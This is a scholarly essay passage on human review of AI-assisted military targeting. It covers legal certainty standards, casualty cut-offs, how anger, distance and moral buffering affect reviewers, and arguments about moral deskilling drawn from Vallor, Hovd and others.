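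Analysts may leave out caveats because they fear that expressing doubt will make them look unreliable. In *The Effects of Communicating Uncertainty on Public Trust in Facts and Numbers* (2020), van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues tested whether that fear is justified, using news-style statistics on subjects such as unemployment. Giving a numerical range made readers notice the uncertainty but reduced their trust only slightly. Vague verbal warnings reduced it more. The readers were members of the public with nothing at stake, so the result may not carry over to a commander who wants a quick answer.

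Research on AI-enriched intelligence, which analysts produce with the help of AI, is at an earlier stage. *AI and Strategic Decision-Making* (2024), the Alan Turing Institute's report for British intelligence bodies, drew on research with analysts and senior officials. Officials varied widely in their technical knowledge. They trusted AI more to detect events than to explain why they happened, and they trusted its findings more when a source that didn't use AI supported those findings. That is sensible if the other source is independent. Such research records what officials say they would do, and doesn't measure whether they read a particular score correctly.

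Pierson finds little American doctrine on how to handle confidence scores or how errors carry through from one intelligence product to the next. Unlike ARI, she concludes that agencies respond to this gap by checking too much by hand and holding machines to a higher standard than people, and she wants software to make the first pass over nearly all imagery. Human analysts make guesses without attaching confidence scores, so a system with a known error rate could well be safer. But until reviewers know how to read the scores, wider use of the software would also lead to more misreadings.

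### How certain must an attacker be?

Suppose the staff conclude there is an 80% chance that the yard's owner is a fighter. Whether they may attack him is disputed. Read literally, the treaty rule that a person counts as a civilian "in case of doubt" would protect him, because a 20% chance of being wrong is a doubt. But some doubt is nearly always present in war, and few lawyers think the rule forbids attacking whenever any doubt remains.

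The International Committee of the Red Cross, in its *Interpretive Guidance* on civilians who take part in fighting (2009), accepts that the standard of certainty cannot be as strict as in a criminal trial. It asks for the certainty that people can reasonably achieve in the circumstances. In its 2003 judgment against Stanislav Galić, a general who commanded the siege of Sarajevo, the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held that nobody may attack a person unless the available information makes it reasonable to believe that the person is a combatant.

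"Reasonable" leaves room for disagreement. Some military lawyers think a reasonable belief is enough even when the attacker still has doubts. Others reply that the presumption would then have no effect, since it exists for cases of doubt. Another dispute is whether the required certainty should depend on the stakes. If a man seems to be aiming a rocket at a crowded barracks, waiting could lead to many deaths, so a soldier might reasonably act on weaker evidence than if the man were asleep. The danger is that a commander who badly wants a target can talk himself into accepting less evidence.

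Wolf describes the choice of a cut-off score as a trade-off between missing fighters and listing civilians. Suppose 99% of people who match a system's whole profile of a fighter are fighters, but only half of all fighters match it completely. Lowering the cut-off to a 90% match would find more fighters but also put more civilians on the list. Wolf argues that commanders must weigh these effects when they decide whether a stricter cut-off is feasible. But Wolf also holds that an attack must meet the minimum standards of distinction regardless of this trade-off, and that a method with an extremely high error rate may be unlawful in itself.

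This makes the choice clearer but does not supply a number. One could get a number by deciding how much worse it is to kill a civilian by mistake than to let a fighter go. If it is nine times as bad, attacking does more good than harm only when the chance that the person is a fighter exceeds 90%. If it is 99 times as bad, the chance must exceed 99%. The law gives no such ratio, and it would be odd to use the same one for a cook in the enemy's army and a man about to launch a rocket.

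Even if everyone agreed on 90%, the staff could not simply set the software's cut-off at 90. A flag is much less likely to be correct in the town with 20 fighters than in the town with 2,000, and a score that was well calibrated last year may not be now. A cut-off also doesn't account for what else the staff could find out. At 92%, with a drone overhead and no hurry, they should probably keep watching, because the duty to verify still applies after the score passes the cut-off.

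Even a 90% rule looks less strict across a campaign. If a force attacks 1,000 people, each with a 90% chance of being a fighter, it should expect to kill about 100 civilians it deliberately targeted, in addition to any bystanders.

### Do numbers make proportionality look too exact?

Critics of quantified targeting worry that staff who can calculate expected deaths will treat the calculation as the legal judgement, even though civilian harm and military advantage have no common unit. The legal scholars Markus Gunneflo and Gregor Noll link this worry to a wider habit of treating war as a problem of harms and benefits, with software used to find the best balance.

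American forces have seen a number take on an unintended meaning. They used a casualty cut-off value, the number of expected civilian deaths above which a strike needed more senior approval, which was reportedly 30 in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The law professor Geoffrey Corn explains that the value determined who had to approve a strike, not what was lawful. But a planner who knows that a 31st expected death would require more senior approval may start to think of 30 as acceptable. The Pentagon had dropped these values from its doctrine by 2018.

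Casualty estimates can also leave out harm that is hard to count. The figure of two deaths for a night strike on the repair yard might not include a second explosion in the fuel store, or farmers who can't get their pumps mended before the harvest. A single figure also doesn't show the spread of possible outcomes. An average of two deaths could mean that two people sleep there every night, or that the yard is empty on four nights out of five and has ten people in it on the fifth. In the second case, the staff can avoid the deaths by waiting for an empty night, if they can find out which nights are empty.

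Some of these complaints are about incomplete numbers, and more numbers would answer them. A brief that gave the chance of an empty yard would be more useful than one that used the phrase "low collateral damage", which one commander could take to mean no deaths and another a dozen. Explicit figures also show how the doubts combine. If there is only an even chance that the vehicle is a launcher, ten such strikes would destroy about five launchers and kill about 20 bystanders. The words "probable launcher, low collateral damage" don't show that trade-off, and nobody could check them afterwards against what happened.

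Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2017), in *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision*, tested how national security professionals respond to probabilities expressed as numbers rather than words. Those given numbers were less willing to support risky actions and more interested in gathering further information. This is evidence against the fear that numbers make decision-makers reckless. But when the professionals had to estimate probabilities themselves, using numbers made their overconfidence worse, especially among the poorest estimators. The experiments used human assessments in hypothetical decisions, so they don't show whether a commander would treat a machine's estimate of 0.84 with the same caution.

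## How do fear, anger and distance affect the decision?

The professionals who became more cautious when they saw numbers were answering hypothetical questions in calm conditions. An officer who reads "rocket launcher, 0.84" in wartime may have spent the night in a shelter or lost a friend to rockets fired from the same area. Another may be thousands of miles from the people on the list. Both strong feelings and a lack of feeling can distort a decision, and writers on military AI disagree about which is more dangerous.

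### Fear, anger and grief

Fear and anger are both unpleasant, but they have opposite effects on how people judge risk. *Effects of Fear and Anger on Perceived Risks of Terrorism* (Jennifer Lerner and colleagues, 2003) studied 973 Americans after the attacks of 11 September 2001, prompting some to feel afraid and others to feel angry. Fear raised people's estimates of the risks ahead, and anger lowered them.

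Anger also affects whom people blame. In *Beyond Simple Pessimism* (1993), Dacher Keltner, Phoebe Ellsworth and Kari Edwards found that angry people tended to hold other people responsible for an ambiguous event, while sad people attributed it more to circumstances. Anger can change what people think they see. In *Emotion Guided Threat Detection* (2010), Jolie Baumann and David DeSteno had participants decide quickly whether someone was holding a gun or a harmless object. Angry participants more often mistook harmless objects for guns, but not guns for harmless objects.

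An angry analyst looking at the repair yard might therefore see launch tubes in a stack of pipes, blame the owner for last night's rockets, and think it unlikely that a strike will go wrong. A frightened analyst is harder to predict, because both choices carry a risk. Striking seems cautious to an analyst who is thinking about the next rocket, while waiting seems cautious to one who is thinking about the family above the workshop.

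The effect of grief is even harder to predict. Sadness might lead an analyst to look for an innocent explanation, but someone mourning a friend is often angry too, and a few minutes of sadness in a laboratory is not much like grief over a death in the unit. All three experiments induced mild feelings in people who were not reviewing targets, so they suggest which mistakes to look for but not how common those mistakes are.

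Exhaustion may affect a decision before the reviewer starts to weigh it. *Battlefield ethics training*, an article on preparing soldiers for moral decisions, cites research that links lost sleep to a reduced ability to notice that a decision raises a moral issue. In one study, tired people took longer over moral decisions but did not make worse ones. A tired reviewer might therefore overlook the risk to the family, yet judge it well once a colleague mentions it. That reviewer also needs more time for each case, and a long queue allows less.

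### What soldiers in Iraq reported

The best wartime evidence on anger comes from troops on the ground. In 2006 the US Army's mental health survey in Iraq asked about battlefield ethics for the first time. It covered 1,320 soldiers and 447 Marines, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Long tours in Iraq may be a minefield for mental health*. In the U.S. Army's *Defense Department Releases Mental Health Assessment Findings*, Major General Gale Pollock, the acting Army surgeon general, said that 10% had mistreated noncombatants or damaged property unnecessarily. *Effectiveness of battlefield-ethics training during combat deployment* (Warner, Appenzeller and colleagues, 2011) later reported the soldiers' answers separately, and some of those figures are higher.

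| What soldiers reported | 2006 (1,320 soldiers) | 2007 (2,195 soldiers) |
|---|---|---|
| Insulted or cursed noncombatants in their presence | 37% | 34% |
| Damaged or destroyed private property unnecessarily | 13% | 14% |
| Hit or kicked a noncombatant unnecessarily | 6% | 6% |
| Would report a unit member for mistreating a noncombatant | 36% | 34% |
| Would report a unit member for injuring or killing an innocent noncombatant | 44% | 41% |

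The survey was anonymous, but some soldiers may still have kept quiet about what they had done, so the true rates of misconduct could be higher.

Pollock said that soldiers with high levels of anger, heavy combat experience or signs of a mental health problem were nearly twice as likely to mistreat noncombatants as those with little anger. Her comparison combines three groups, so it can't isolate the effect of anger. In *Unethical battlefield conduct reported by soldiers serving in the Iraq War* (2013), Wilk, Bliese and colleagues estimated each factor's link to unethical conduct separately. On a scale where 0 means no link and higher numbers mean a stronger one, the link was 0.30 for aggression, 0.14 for witnessing atrocities, 0.13 for fighting and only 0.04 for post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD).

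The figure for aggression needs some care, because a soldier who hits people will probably score high on both aggression and misconduct. Anger may also lead to mistreatment, but a violent month could produce both, so the direction is uncertain. Warner and colleagues studied one brigade and found that the frequency and intensity of combat best predicted misconduct, while PTSD did not predict it once they controlled for combat. If the same holds for reviewers, a commander worried about their judgement would learn more from their recent experiences than from a PTSD diagnosis.

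Angry soldiers don't have to act on their anger. Pollock stressed that under good leaders, people who have a bad thought don't act on it. In the brigade that Warner and colleagues studied, officers led discussions of film scenes about the treatment of civilians. Reports of needless damage to property fell from 13.6% before this training to 5.0% a few months after it. The study had no untrained brigade for comparison, so something else may have contributed to the drop.

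None of this research measured targeting decisions. It studied soldiers who met civilians face to face, so any effect of anger on a staff officer's decisions is an inference. For the officer, the nearest equivalent to kicking a civilian would be approving a doubtful strike the morning after a friend's death.

### Screens, numbers and divided work

In the early 1960s, the psychologist Stanley Milgram showed that people can be much less willing to hurt someone they can see. An experimenter told volunteers to give a "learner" increasingly strong electric shocks for mistakes in a memory test. The shocks were fake and the learner was an actor. *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design* (Cummings, 2006) reports that 35% of the volunteers refused to go on when the learner was out of sight, and 70% when they could see him. In Milgram's own results, the 70% comes from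 a version in which volunteers had to force the learner's hand onto a metal plate. When he was simply in the same room, 60% refused.

Cummings also draws on Dave Grossman, a military historian and psychologist, who argues that soldiers resist killing at close quarters but almost never refuse to fire from far away. This pattern fits Milgram's results, but it is weaker evidence because an artillery crew differs from an infantryman in much more than distance. For example, the crew is in less danger and works as a team.

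Reviewers can stop seeing a victim as a person when they know him by a number, even if a camera could show him to them. *Crimes of Dispassion*, by Renic and Schwarz, quotes an American intelligence source on the people whom special forces hunted with drones. Analysts knew each one as a "selector", an identifier such as a phone number, and after a while stopped using his name. The source thought this dehumanised people before anyone had asked whether killing them was legitimate. This is one anonymous account, but reviewers could likewise come to see the yard's owner only as his score of 76.

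Dividing the work adds to the distance. The psychologist Herbert Kelman, whose work on massacres Renic and Schwarz use, argued that routine leaves fewer moments when a moral question can come up and keeps people's attention on the details of their own task. One person confirms the vehicle at the repair yard, another chooses the weapon, and a third estimates the blast, and each can do the job well without thinking about the mechanic.

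Some distance is useful, though, because an analyst who is too upset to look closely at a picture of children can't help them. Cummings accepts that police officers and doctors need distance to do their work.

### Drone crews

Filler argues in *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* that prolonged surveillance with good cameras often makes remote crews feel close to the people they target, an effect he calls "cognitive combat intimacy". Critics often assume instead that killing by remote control feels like a video game. But a crew may watch a man play with his children for days, then kill him and watch people collect the body, while an infantryman may see far less of the person he shoots.

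Wayne Chappelle and colleagues (2014), in *An Analysis of Post-Traumatic Stress Symptoms in United States Air Force Drone Operators*, surveyed 1,084 operators and found that 4.3% had symptoms severe enough to fit a diagnosis of PTSD, compared with the 10–18% they cite for troops returning from deployment. Jean Otto and Bryant Webber (2013) compared the health records of 709 Air Force drone pilots with those of 5,256 pilots of crewed aircraft. After adjusting for differences such as age and past deployments, they found similar rates of mental health problems in the two groups.

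These studies measured distress, not the quality of people's judgement. Watching someone closely may make killing them harder to bear without making mistakes easier to notice. The team in Kabul watched Zemerai Ahmadi for eight hours and still mistook him for a bomber.

Drone crews are also an imperfect guide to how reviewers feel, because many reviewers never watch a target for long. A reviewer with seven minutes to assess the yard sees a box, a score and a casualty estimate. Barack Obama, who oversaw drone strikes from Washington, may be a closer comparison. In a remark that Renic and Schwarz quote, he said the machinery of the programme "started becoming too easy", and that he had to remind those involved that it wasn't target practice. The people who approved the strikes could have found it easy even if the crews found the work harrowing. If software replaces days of watching with a summary,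 more of the people involved will be in Obama's position.

### The machine as a moral buffer

Moral buffering occurs when people feel less responsible for a decision because a machine stands between them and the result. Cummings, then an engineer at MIT, made the original argument that a screen keeps users at a physical and emotional distance from the people they affect, and that users also tend to treat a complex system as if it had a will of its own. Airline pilots, for instance, ask of their autopilot, "Why did it do that?" In an earlier study that she cites, 29 computer science students held computers at least partly responsible for errors. A user who thinks this way can shift some of the blame to the machine.

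Cummings's clearest example is APACHE, a hospital scoring system that estimates whether further treatment of a very ill patient would be futile. Its designers meant doctors to consult it as one source of advice, but a doctor who switches off life support can feel that the computer made the decision. Because the system is usually right, busy staff may start to follow it by default. Cummings also describes a military mission-planning program whose help feature was a cheerful cartoon dog. She thought the dog could make it easier to forget what the missions were for.

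Moral buffering is different from automation bias. An officer who trusts a machine too much may still feel guilty about the result. With moral buffering, an officer may doubt the machine's answer but approve the strike because some of the blame will fall on the machine. The two effects can reinforce each other. Dobos and colleagues suggest that people may defer to a machine partly to protect themselves from guilt if the decision turns out badly. Filler sees the same temptation among senior leaders and calls it a "moral car wash", in which layers of scores and procedures make violence feel technically authorised.

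Cummings had no experiment of her own showing that moral buffers make decisions worse. The best support she cites is a flight-simulator study by Linda Skitka and colleagues (2000), in which people who had to justify their performance made fewer commission and omission errors, apparently because they checked more. A reviewer who feels less accountable might therefore check less, although having to explain oneself to a researcher is not quite the same as feeling responsible.

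### How responsible do cadets feel?

*Fire! Do Not Fire!* (Salatino, Prével and colleagues, 2023) reports a pilot study that measured part of the effect, run by a team including researchers at Belgium's Royal Military Academy. In it, 31 cadets played drone operators. Their screen showed a grid with at most one enemy and many groups of ten allied soldiers. If a cadet left an enemy alone, five allies would die. An attack would kill the enemy, but in the difficult cases it might also kill 10, 20 or 30 allies, with a probability of 10% to 50%. If 20 allies each faced a 20% risk, for example, attacking would lead to four allied deaths on average, and holding fire would lead to five.

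The cadets did this with a basic display, with a gauge that showed the risk to allies, and with a system that recommended whether to attack. After each block, they rated how responsible they felt for their decisions, from −100 (not at all) to 100 (entirely).

| Help from the machine | Average felt responsibility | Choices with the lowest expected losses |
|---|---|---|
| Basic display | 84 | 94% |
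| Gauge showing the risk | 72 | 93% |
| Recommendation | 59 | 96% |

The cadets felt clearly less responsible with either kind of help than with the basic display. The further drop from 72 to 59 could be due to chance. But the help did not significantly change how often they attacked. They made slightly better choices with the recommendation than with the gauge.

People may understate their responsibility to avoid blame, so the researchers also used an indirect measure. When people do something deliberately, the delay before its effect tends to seem shorter. *Obedience induces agentic shifts by increasing the perceived time between own action* describes how psychologists use this illusion to measure the sense of agency, the feeling of having caused something. The Belgian cadets heard a tone shortly after confirming each choice and estimated the delay. The machine's help made no significant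 difference to their estimates. The cadets may have felt just as much in control of the button but still judged themselves less responsible for the decision. It is also possible that the measure didn't work because hearing a tone is too unlike causing a death.

No civilians were at risk in the pilot. Salatino, Prével and colleagues (2025) added that risk in *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction*, which tested 36 cadets and officers who had either 15 or 4 seconds to decide. Felt responsibility averaged 75 without AI and 69 with it, and 73 with 15 seconds and 71 with 4 seconds. These differences are small on a 200-point scale, and the researchers report no effect of either the AI or the deadline on how often people attacked.

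In the team's fuller study, *Influence of AI Behavior on Human Moral Decisions, Agency, and Responsibility* (*Scientific Reports*, 2025), cadets made decisions without AI, with an AI that leaned towards attacking, and with one that leaned towards restraint. Their decisions in the morally difficult cases shifted with the advice, and they reported feeling less responsible with either AI than with none. Their sense of agency, measured indirectly, was stronger in the difficult cases.

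These experiments are the most direct evidence of moral buffering in a military task, but they don't show whether people who feel less responsible also take less care, which would be its most worrying consequence. A cadet who had advice and says he feels less responsible may simply be describing a shared decision. The pilot study couldn't detect reduced care because its recommendations never favoured the choice with higher expected losses. A test would need to include some bad advice and check whether the cadets who felt least responsible were the ones who failed to notice it.

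A civilian experiment suggests that having a choice affects how responsible people feel. Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026), in *Don't blame me*, had 274 people supervise a simulated delivery drone through ten emergencies. An AI let them choose from all six possible actions, or from only four, two or one. In the last emergency, the drone crashed whatever they did. People with a single option felt less responsible than everyone else, but those with two options felt about as responsible as those with six.

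The single-option group could refuse to act, but they did so in only 22 of 700 decisions, presumably because refusing would not save the drone. A screen that offers one target for approval looks similar, except that rejecting a target is often a good outcome. Reviewers may keep their sense of responsibility if they are free to reject targets, but they may be closer to the single-option group if each rejection means an argument with a superior.

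People may also behave worse when a machine does the work. Scientific American describes research published in *Nature* in which people were more likely to cheat when they delegated a task to AI, especially if they could do so without explicitly telling it to be dishonest. Similarly, a commander who lowers a targeting cut-off from 70 to 60 never has to order anyone to attack a civilian. But the participants gained from cheating, so the comparison is loose.

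### Would killing without feeling be safer?

The roboticist Ronald Arkin has argued for years that machines could behave better in war than people do. A robot would not fear for its life or want revenge for a dead friend, and its designers could leave out the emotions that cloud a soldier's judgement. Arkin has cited the Army's Iraq survey as evidence of how badly soldiers can behave. He also thinks a machine could avoid "scenario fulfillment", the distortion that experts blamed for the false reports aboard the Vincennes.

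Renic and Schwarz accept that rage causes atrocities but argue that some of the worst killing in history was cold and systematic. In the Boer War, the British commander Herbert Kitchener organised drives across the country like a shooting party and measured success by a weekly "bag" of killed, captured and wounded. The Nazis sorted camp prisoners into categories marked by coloured triangles. Renic and Schwarz use the camps as the extreme case of a process that also exists in milder forms, and do not equate autonomous weapons with genocide.

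Their most relevant example is Vietnam. Defense Secretary Robert McNamara, a former car executive, believed that enough data could make war controllable, and the American military measured progress by counting enemy dead. Soldiers could treat anyone in a conical hat or loose black clothes as a possible enemy. Because deaths counted as progress, soldiers were rewarded for killing people whose status they had hardly checked.

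Renic and Schwarz explain such cases with Kelman's three processes. Authorisation lets people feel that someone above them has settled the moral question. Routine keeps the question from coming up again, and dehumanisation makes the victim seem not to matter. They expect autonomous weapons to strengthen all three, partly because a machine that seems objective has its own authority.

Renic and Schwarz's history is good evidence that removing anger is not enough. It is less useful for judging how dangerous systems are in general, because they chose cases that ended in atrocity, and armies also use systems, such as no-strike lists, to restrain themselves. Renic and Schwarz acknowledge that ordinary military organisation can be harmless, and they direct their criticism at systems that put classifying and eliminating people before everything else. Passion was also present in their examples, since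 a soldier in Vietnam could hate the people he was killing even if his commander wanted only a higher body count.

Filler also rejects the case for dispassionate machines because he thinks it confuses consistency with morality. He writes that a machine does not seek revenge but also cannot recognise mercy. Yet he thinks refusing to use AI can also be wrong. If a commander knowingly chooses a less discriminating human process over a more precise AI system, the extra civilian deaths are partly the result of that choice.

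Arkin's argument, like that of Renic and Schwarz, is mainly about autonomous weapons. When a person reviews the machine's output, that person's anger can still affect the decision. The software may rate the yard's owner at 76 without any anger, but a vengeful officer decides whether 76 is enough. A reader's comment on Schneier's post about *Black Box Warfare* says that participants who felt more vengeful approved more strikes. The machine's lack of anger helps only if its output gives the officer a reason to stop, for example by marking a child he would have overlooked.

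Kelman's processes fit a human reviewer rather well. The nomination seems to carry authority because superiors chose the system, it may be the fortieth of the shift, and the person in it appears as a number. But unlike an autonomous weapon, the reviewer can still be troubled by what is on the screen. Someone who sees two children cross the yard may feel reluctant and ask for another drone pass. That reluctance is not a reliable safeguard. Holbrook's participants usually gave way to the robot even though they had seen pictures of children beforehand.

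A reviewer's anger may be most dangerous when combined with a machine's coldness. A reviewer who wants revenge has a motive to kill but may lack targets or hesitate to choose them himself. A machine can supply a long list of names with a score beside each, and one Israeli officer told +972 Magazine that the machine's coldness made the killing easier. An experiment could test the combination by making some reviewers angry and planting mistakes in nominations from both software and human analysts. Anger should impair their checking less for the software's nominations than for the analysts' if a dispassionate source steadies reviewers, and more if it acts as a moral buffer.

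## Does reliance on machines erode moral judgement?

Moral deskilling means losing the ability to make moral judgements through lack of practice. An angry officer may approve a bad strike but judge the next case well after a night's sleep. Deskilling would set in more slowly and might not wear off, and it could affect even an officer who is calm, well rested and willing to take full responsibility for every strike. *The Future of Military Virtue*, by the philosopher Shannon Vallor (2013), contains the best-known argument that military machines could cause it. Vallor wrote mainly about autonomous weapons, but much of her argument applies to people who review a machine's proposals.

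### Practical wisdom

Vallor starts from Aristotle, who thought that people become just by doing just things, much as they learn a craft by working at it. In this tradition, a virtue is a settled trait of character that leads someone to act well, reliably and for the right reasons. Moral skill is the know-how that a virtue needs. An officer can have the skill without the virtue and still approve a strike they can see is wrong, to please a superior. But an officer who wants to do right and lacks the skill will often make the wrong decision.

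Practical wisdom, which Aristotle called *phronesis*, is the ability to see what matters in a particular situation and work out what to do about it. In *Artificial Intelligence and Data Biases*, Ringquist and Thompson (2026), who teach at the US Army's Command and General Staff School, contrast it with technical skill, which follows fixed rules to produce something. A targeting officer could know the law of war by heart and still lack practical wisdom, because no rulebook lists every detail that might count against a strike.

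*Tools of war and virtue* (Hovd, 2023) retells an example from Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger. In 2004, villagers near Afghanistan's border with Pakistan spotted Scharre's sniper team. A girl of five or six then came along the trail with some goats, acting as a lookout for Taliban fighters. By Scharre's account, the law of war made her a legitimate target, but when the team later discussed what else they could have done, nobody mentioned shooting her. Wood and Rebera use a milder example, in which a soldier has a clear shot at an enemy who is bathing or enjoying the sun. They point out that people can hold back because they notice something that matters, even if they weren't looking for it.

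### Vallor's argument

The argument has six steps:

1. People gain moral skill by making moral decisions again and again in real situations, with good examples to follow and someone to correct them.
2. Machines are taking over decisions about whom to attack, when, and with how much force.
3. Supervising a machine that makes these decisions does not give a person the same practice.
4. Soldiers will therefore lose their moral skill or never gain it.
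5. Without that skill, they cannot have military virtues such as courage, honour and compassion.
6. Without those virtues, an armed force loses its standing as a profession with a moral purpose, and little separates its killing from that of criminals or mercenaries.

Vallor presents this as a danger that armed forces could still avoid. She accepts that whether a technology deskills people is an empirical question and depends on how they use it.

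The third step matters most for human review, because official policy relies on a person checking the machine. She gives several reasons to doubt that checking a machine's decisions keeps people practised at making their own. A supervisor may have a fraction of a second to veto an attack, or dozens of machines to watch at once, and so may have less freedom to decide than an air traffic controller. More fundamentally, people learn to overrule decisions well by making many such decisions themselves, and new supervisors can't do that once machines make them all.

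She extends the point to software that only gives advice. Researchers at West Point had developed an algorithm to rank the most valuable targets in a terrorist network, and it tended to put mid-level lieutenants above top commanders. She asks what moral skill officers would still need if they relied on such software to decide whom to target, which weapon to use, when to strike, and whether to kill or capture.

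A medical experiment supports the idea that supervisors need skill themselves. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes a study in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, the least experienced radiologists gave the right rating only 20% of the time, compared with 46% for the most experienced. Both groups were right about 80% of the time when the suggestion was correct. If beginners learn only by approving a machine's work, they may never become as skilled as the most experienced group. But skill is not enough by itself, since even the most experienced radiologists gave the wrong rating more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong.

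Vallor argues that moral skill matters even in snap decisions, which soldiers have always had to make in terrible conditions with little time for reflection. In her view, practised virtue is what makes a quick decision a good one, because an experienced person sees the right course without working through principles. She also thinks losing moral skill would matter even if machines made better decisions than people. People regret the loss of handicrafts although factories make good furniture, and she considers moral skill far more valuable than carpentry. She adds that military virtue restrains soldiers, helps them live with what they have done, and makes a lasting peace easier to achieve.

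When lives are at stake, the hardest part of Vallor's argument to accept is the claim that moral skill has value in itself. Suppose a machine would spare the family above the workshop and a skilled officer would kill them by mistake. The family has little reason to care about the officer's moral development. Vallor accepts that any reduction in civilian deaths must count, but denies that it settles the question. Her argument is stronger where machines are good but imperfect, because someone then has to recognise the cases they get wrong.

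### What a reviewer would stop practising

Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues divide ethical decision-making into stages: recognising the morally relevant features of a situation, weighing them, reaching an overall judgement and acting on it. They compare this skill to a muscle that wastes away without use, and describe a vicious circle in which people who have lost it must rely on machines even more.

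In the repair yard case, noticing would probably suffer first. An analyst who has to describe the whole yard from raw footage sees the launcher-shaped vehicle, the washing on the line above the workshop and the farmers queuing with broken pumps. If the software draws a box around the vehicle, the analyst can finish the job without looking at anything else. After a year of this, the analyst might not see the washing even when there is time to look.

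Reviewers would also weigh casualties differently. When the system estimates two casualties and recommends a night strike, the reviewer only has to decide whether that number is acceptable. Nobody has to picture the two people, or ask what the town will do if one of them is its only mechanic. Refusing also takes practice, because it means telling a superior that a target everyone else has approved should come off the list. A reviewer who has approved several thousand nominations in a row may not know how to word an objection or whom to take it to.

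However, software also gives reviewers more decisions to make. Someone who used to judge a hundred targets a year and now judges fifty a day has far more opportunities to practise, but glancing at a box and a score exercises very little judgement. The value of practice also depends on correction, which is part of the first premise. A reviewer who never hears what happened after a strike gets little correction, with or without software. Experience may therefore build less moral skill than the argument assumes. In the proportionality experiment by De Wijze, Statman and colleagues, combat experience made no real difference to how many civilian deaths officers would accept.

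### Does the loss lie in people or in institutions?

Hovd argues that Vallor assumes, without saying so, that military virtue is a special kind of virtue that people can acquire only in war. If military virtue is instead ordinary courage and compassion applied to war, decent people bring most of it with them when they join the military. They would have to learn how a new weapon works, but they would not lose their sense of right and wrong because a machine did the shooting.

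The main example is Hugh Thompson, an American helicopter pilot whom Vallor also admires. In March 1968, American soldiers murdered between 347 and 504 unarmed people at My Lai and a neighbouring hamlet in Vietnam. Thompson landed his helicopter between the advancing troops and the fleeing villagers. Hovd notes that Thompson had been a boy scout and had grown up in a disciplined, religious family that denounced racism in the American South. Much of the character he showed at My Lai may have come from this upbringing.

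Hovd adds that the average soldier sees too little combat to form habits from it alone. The assumption that moral judgement in war requires combat experience would also undermine civilian control, since members of Congress who had never fought could not judge the army's conduct.

The criticism has some basis, because Vallor wrote in a later paper (2015) that soldiers can acquire these virtues only in war, not in a classroom or even a simulator. But her argument can hold with the weaker premise that a kind person who has never reviewed a strike may still need practice to know which details of a drone picture should cause concern. Thompson could also see the villagers from his helicopter, whereas a reviewer with the same upbringing who sees only a score of 76 may never find out that there is anything to stop.

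That last point is close to Hovd's own theory, which holds that a skill depends partly on its surroundings. When the NBA widened the lane in front of the basket in 1951 and 1964, its tallest stars became less dominant, even though they had not forgotten how to play. In the same way, a new technology can change an armed force so much that its members' moral abilities no longer fit the decisions they face.

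Hovd's military example is the American drone campaign. Drones made air strikes cheaper and removed the risk to pilots, so the United States could carry out many more of them. Harold Koh, the State Department's legal adviser under Barack Obama, defended the strikes by arguing that nothing about the technology itself was unlawful and that American forces had targeted enemy leaders from the air since the Second World War. Hovd objects that this argument leaves out the scale of the strikes and what life is like for people who have armed drones over their homes day after day. No operator can see that either, so the most serious loss of moral judgement may occur among the leaders responsible for the whole campaign.

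Hovd and Vallor also disagree about what would count as a loss. Hovd thinks it is mostly harmless for moral knowledge to move from people into rules and equipment, provided that the institution keeps it. Vallor would regret the change even then. A no-strike list, for example, stores a moral judgement about hospitals and schools so that analysts don't have to make it afresh. It works well for a listed clinic but not for one that opened last week. An institution can safely hand over much of its moral knowledge to lists and software, but it still needs some people who notice what those tools leave out.

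### Is deskilling the right word?

Guha and Galliott (2023), in *Autonomous Systems and Moral De-Skilling*, agree that the question is critically important but doubt this framing of it. They argue that deskilling may be the wrong concept, that writers confuse the warrior with the soldier, and that the worry rests on a highly speculative picture of autonomous weapons.

The concept of deskilling comes from Harry Braverman, a Marxist writer who described in 1974 how factory managers split skilled work into small tasks that almost anyone could do. He was mainly concerned with power. The knowledge needed to make the product remained in the machines and among the managers, while the workers lost control of their work and became easy to replace. A machinist who lost his job this way had not forgotten how to cut metal. Moral deskilling is a claim about changes in a person's own abilities, so evidence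 that an industry replaced its craftsmen does little to support it.

Whether targeting officers could lose the practice that matters depends on whether it is a warrior's or a soldier's. In common usage, a warrior wins personal honour by facing an enemy, while a soldier belongs to a disciplined force and serves a state under orders. Most targeting officers have never had a warrior's practice, so software can't take it from them, but they get a soldier's practice in using force lawfully and with restraint every day, and could lose it.

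The complaint about speculation is weaker for decision-support systems, which armed forces already use on a large scale. But claims about how these systems affect their users' moral judgement over several years are still mostly predictions.

A further objection is that machines create new skills. Vallor herself notes that computers freed many office workers from filing and copying to do more demanding work. In *Lethal Autonomous Weapons and the Rise of Violence without Moral Restraints*, Güneysu reports Biggar's view that soldiers will end up "differently skilled". Wood and Rebera suggest that an operator could get to know a system as a handler knows an animal, and learn to notice small signs that it is near the limit of what it can do. Vallor suggests that software could even train moral skill, for example by highlighting morally important features of a battlefield or showing soldiers how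 their decisions compare with the standards of their profession.

Güneysu replies that being differently skilled is no different from being deskilled if the new skills are of a lower level. That assumes what he needs to show, since learning how a complicated system fails is not obviously a lesser skill. A better reply is that the new skill may not replace the old one, so a reviewer could get better at catching the system's errors while getting worse at moral judgement. A reviewer who knows that the model confuses drilling rigs with launchers will catch more wrong labels, but that knowledge doesn't help anyone decide whether destroying a real launcher is worth killing the family who live above it.

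### New arguments about opaque systems

Most modern AI is opaque to some degree, meaning its users cannot fully see how it gets from its data to its answer. This gives the argument a new form, because a reviewer who cannot follow the reasoning can only accept the answer or start again from the evidence.

Ringquist and Thompson argue that if people become just by doing just acts, they also become deferential by deferring. An officer who accepts the software's answer forty times a shift is forming a habit, even with full authority to reject it. This could damage the officer's judgement even if the software's answers were better than the officer's own. Ringquist and Thompson connect this with *akrasia*, Aristotle's term for weakness of will, because it is tempting to take the quick, technically correct answer now and neglect the judgement that commanders will need later, when they sometimes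 have to plan without AI.

This version fits human review better than the original, but it may be too broad. Commanders have always accepted most of what good staff officers tell them, and many have kept their judgement. Relying on staff may differ from relying on a machine because a commander can ask a staff officer why and learn from the answer. Ringquist and Thompson do not oppose the use of AI, and they think an officer who routinely ignores a helpful tool lacks prudence. They offer no measurements of lost skill.

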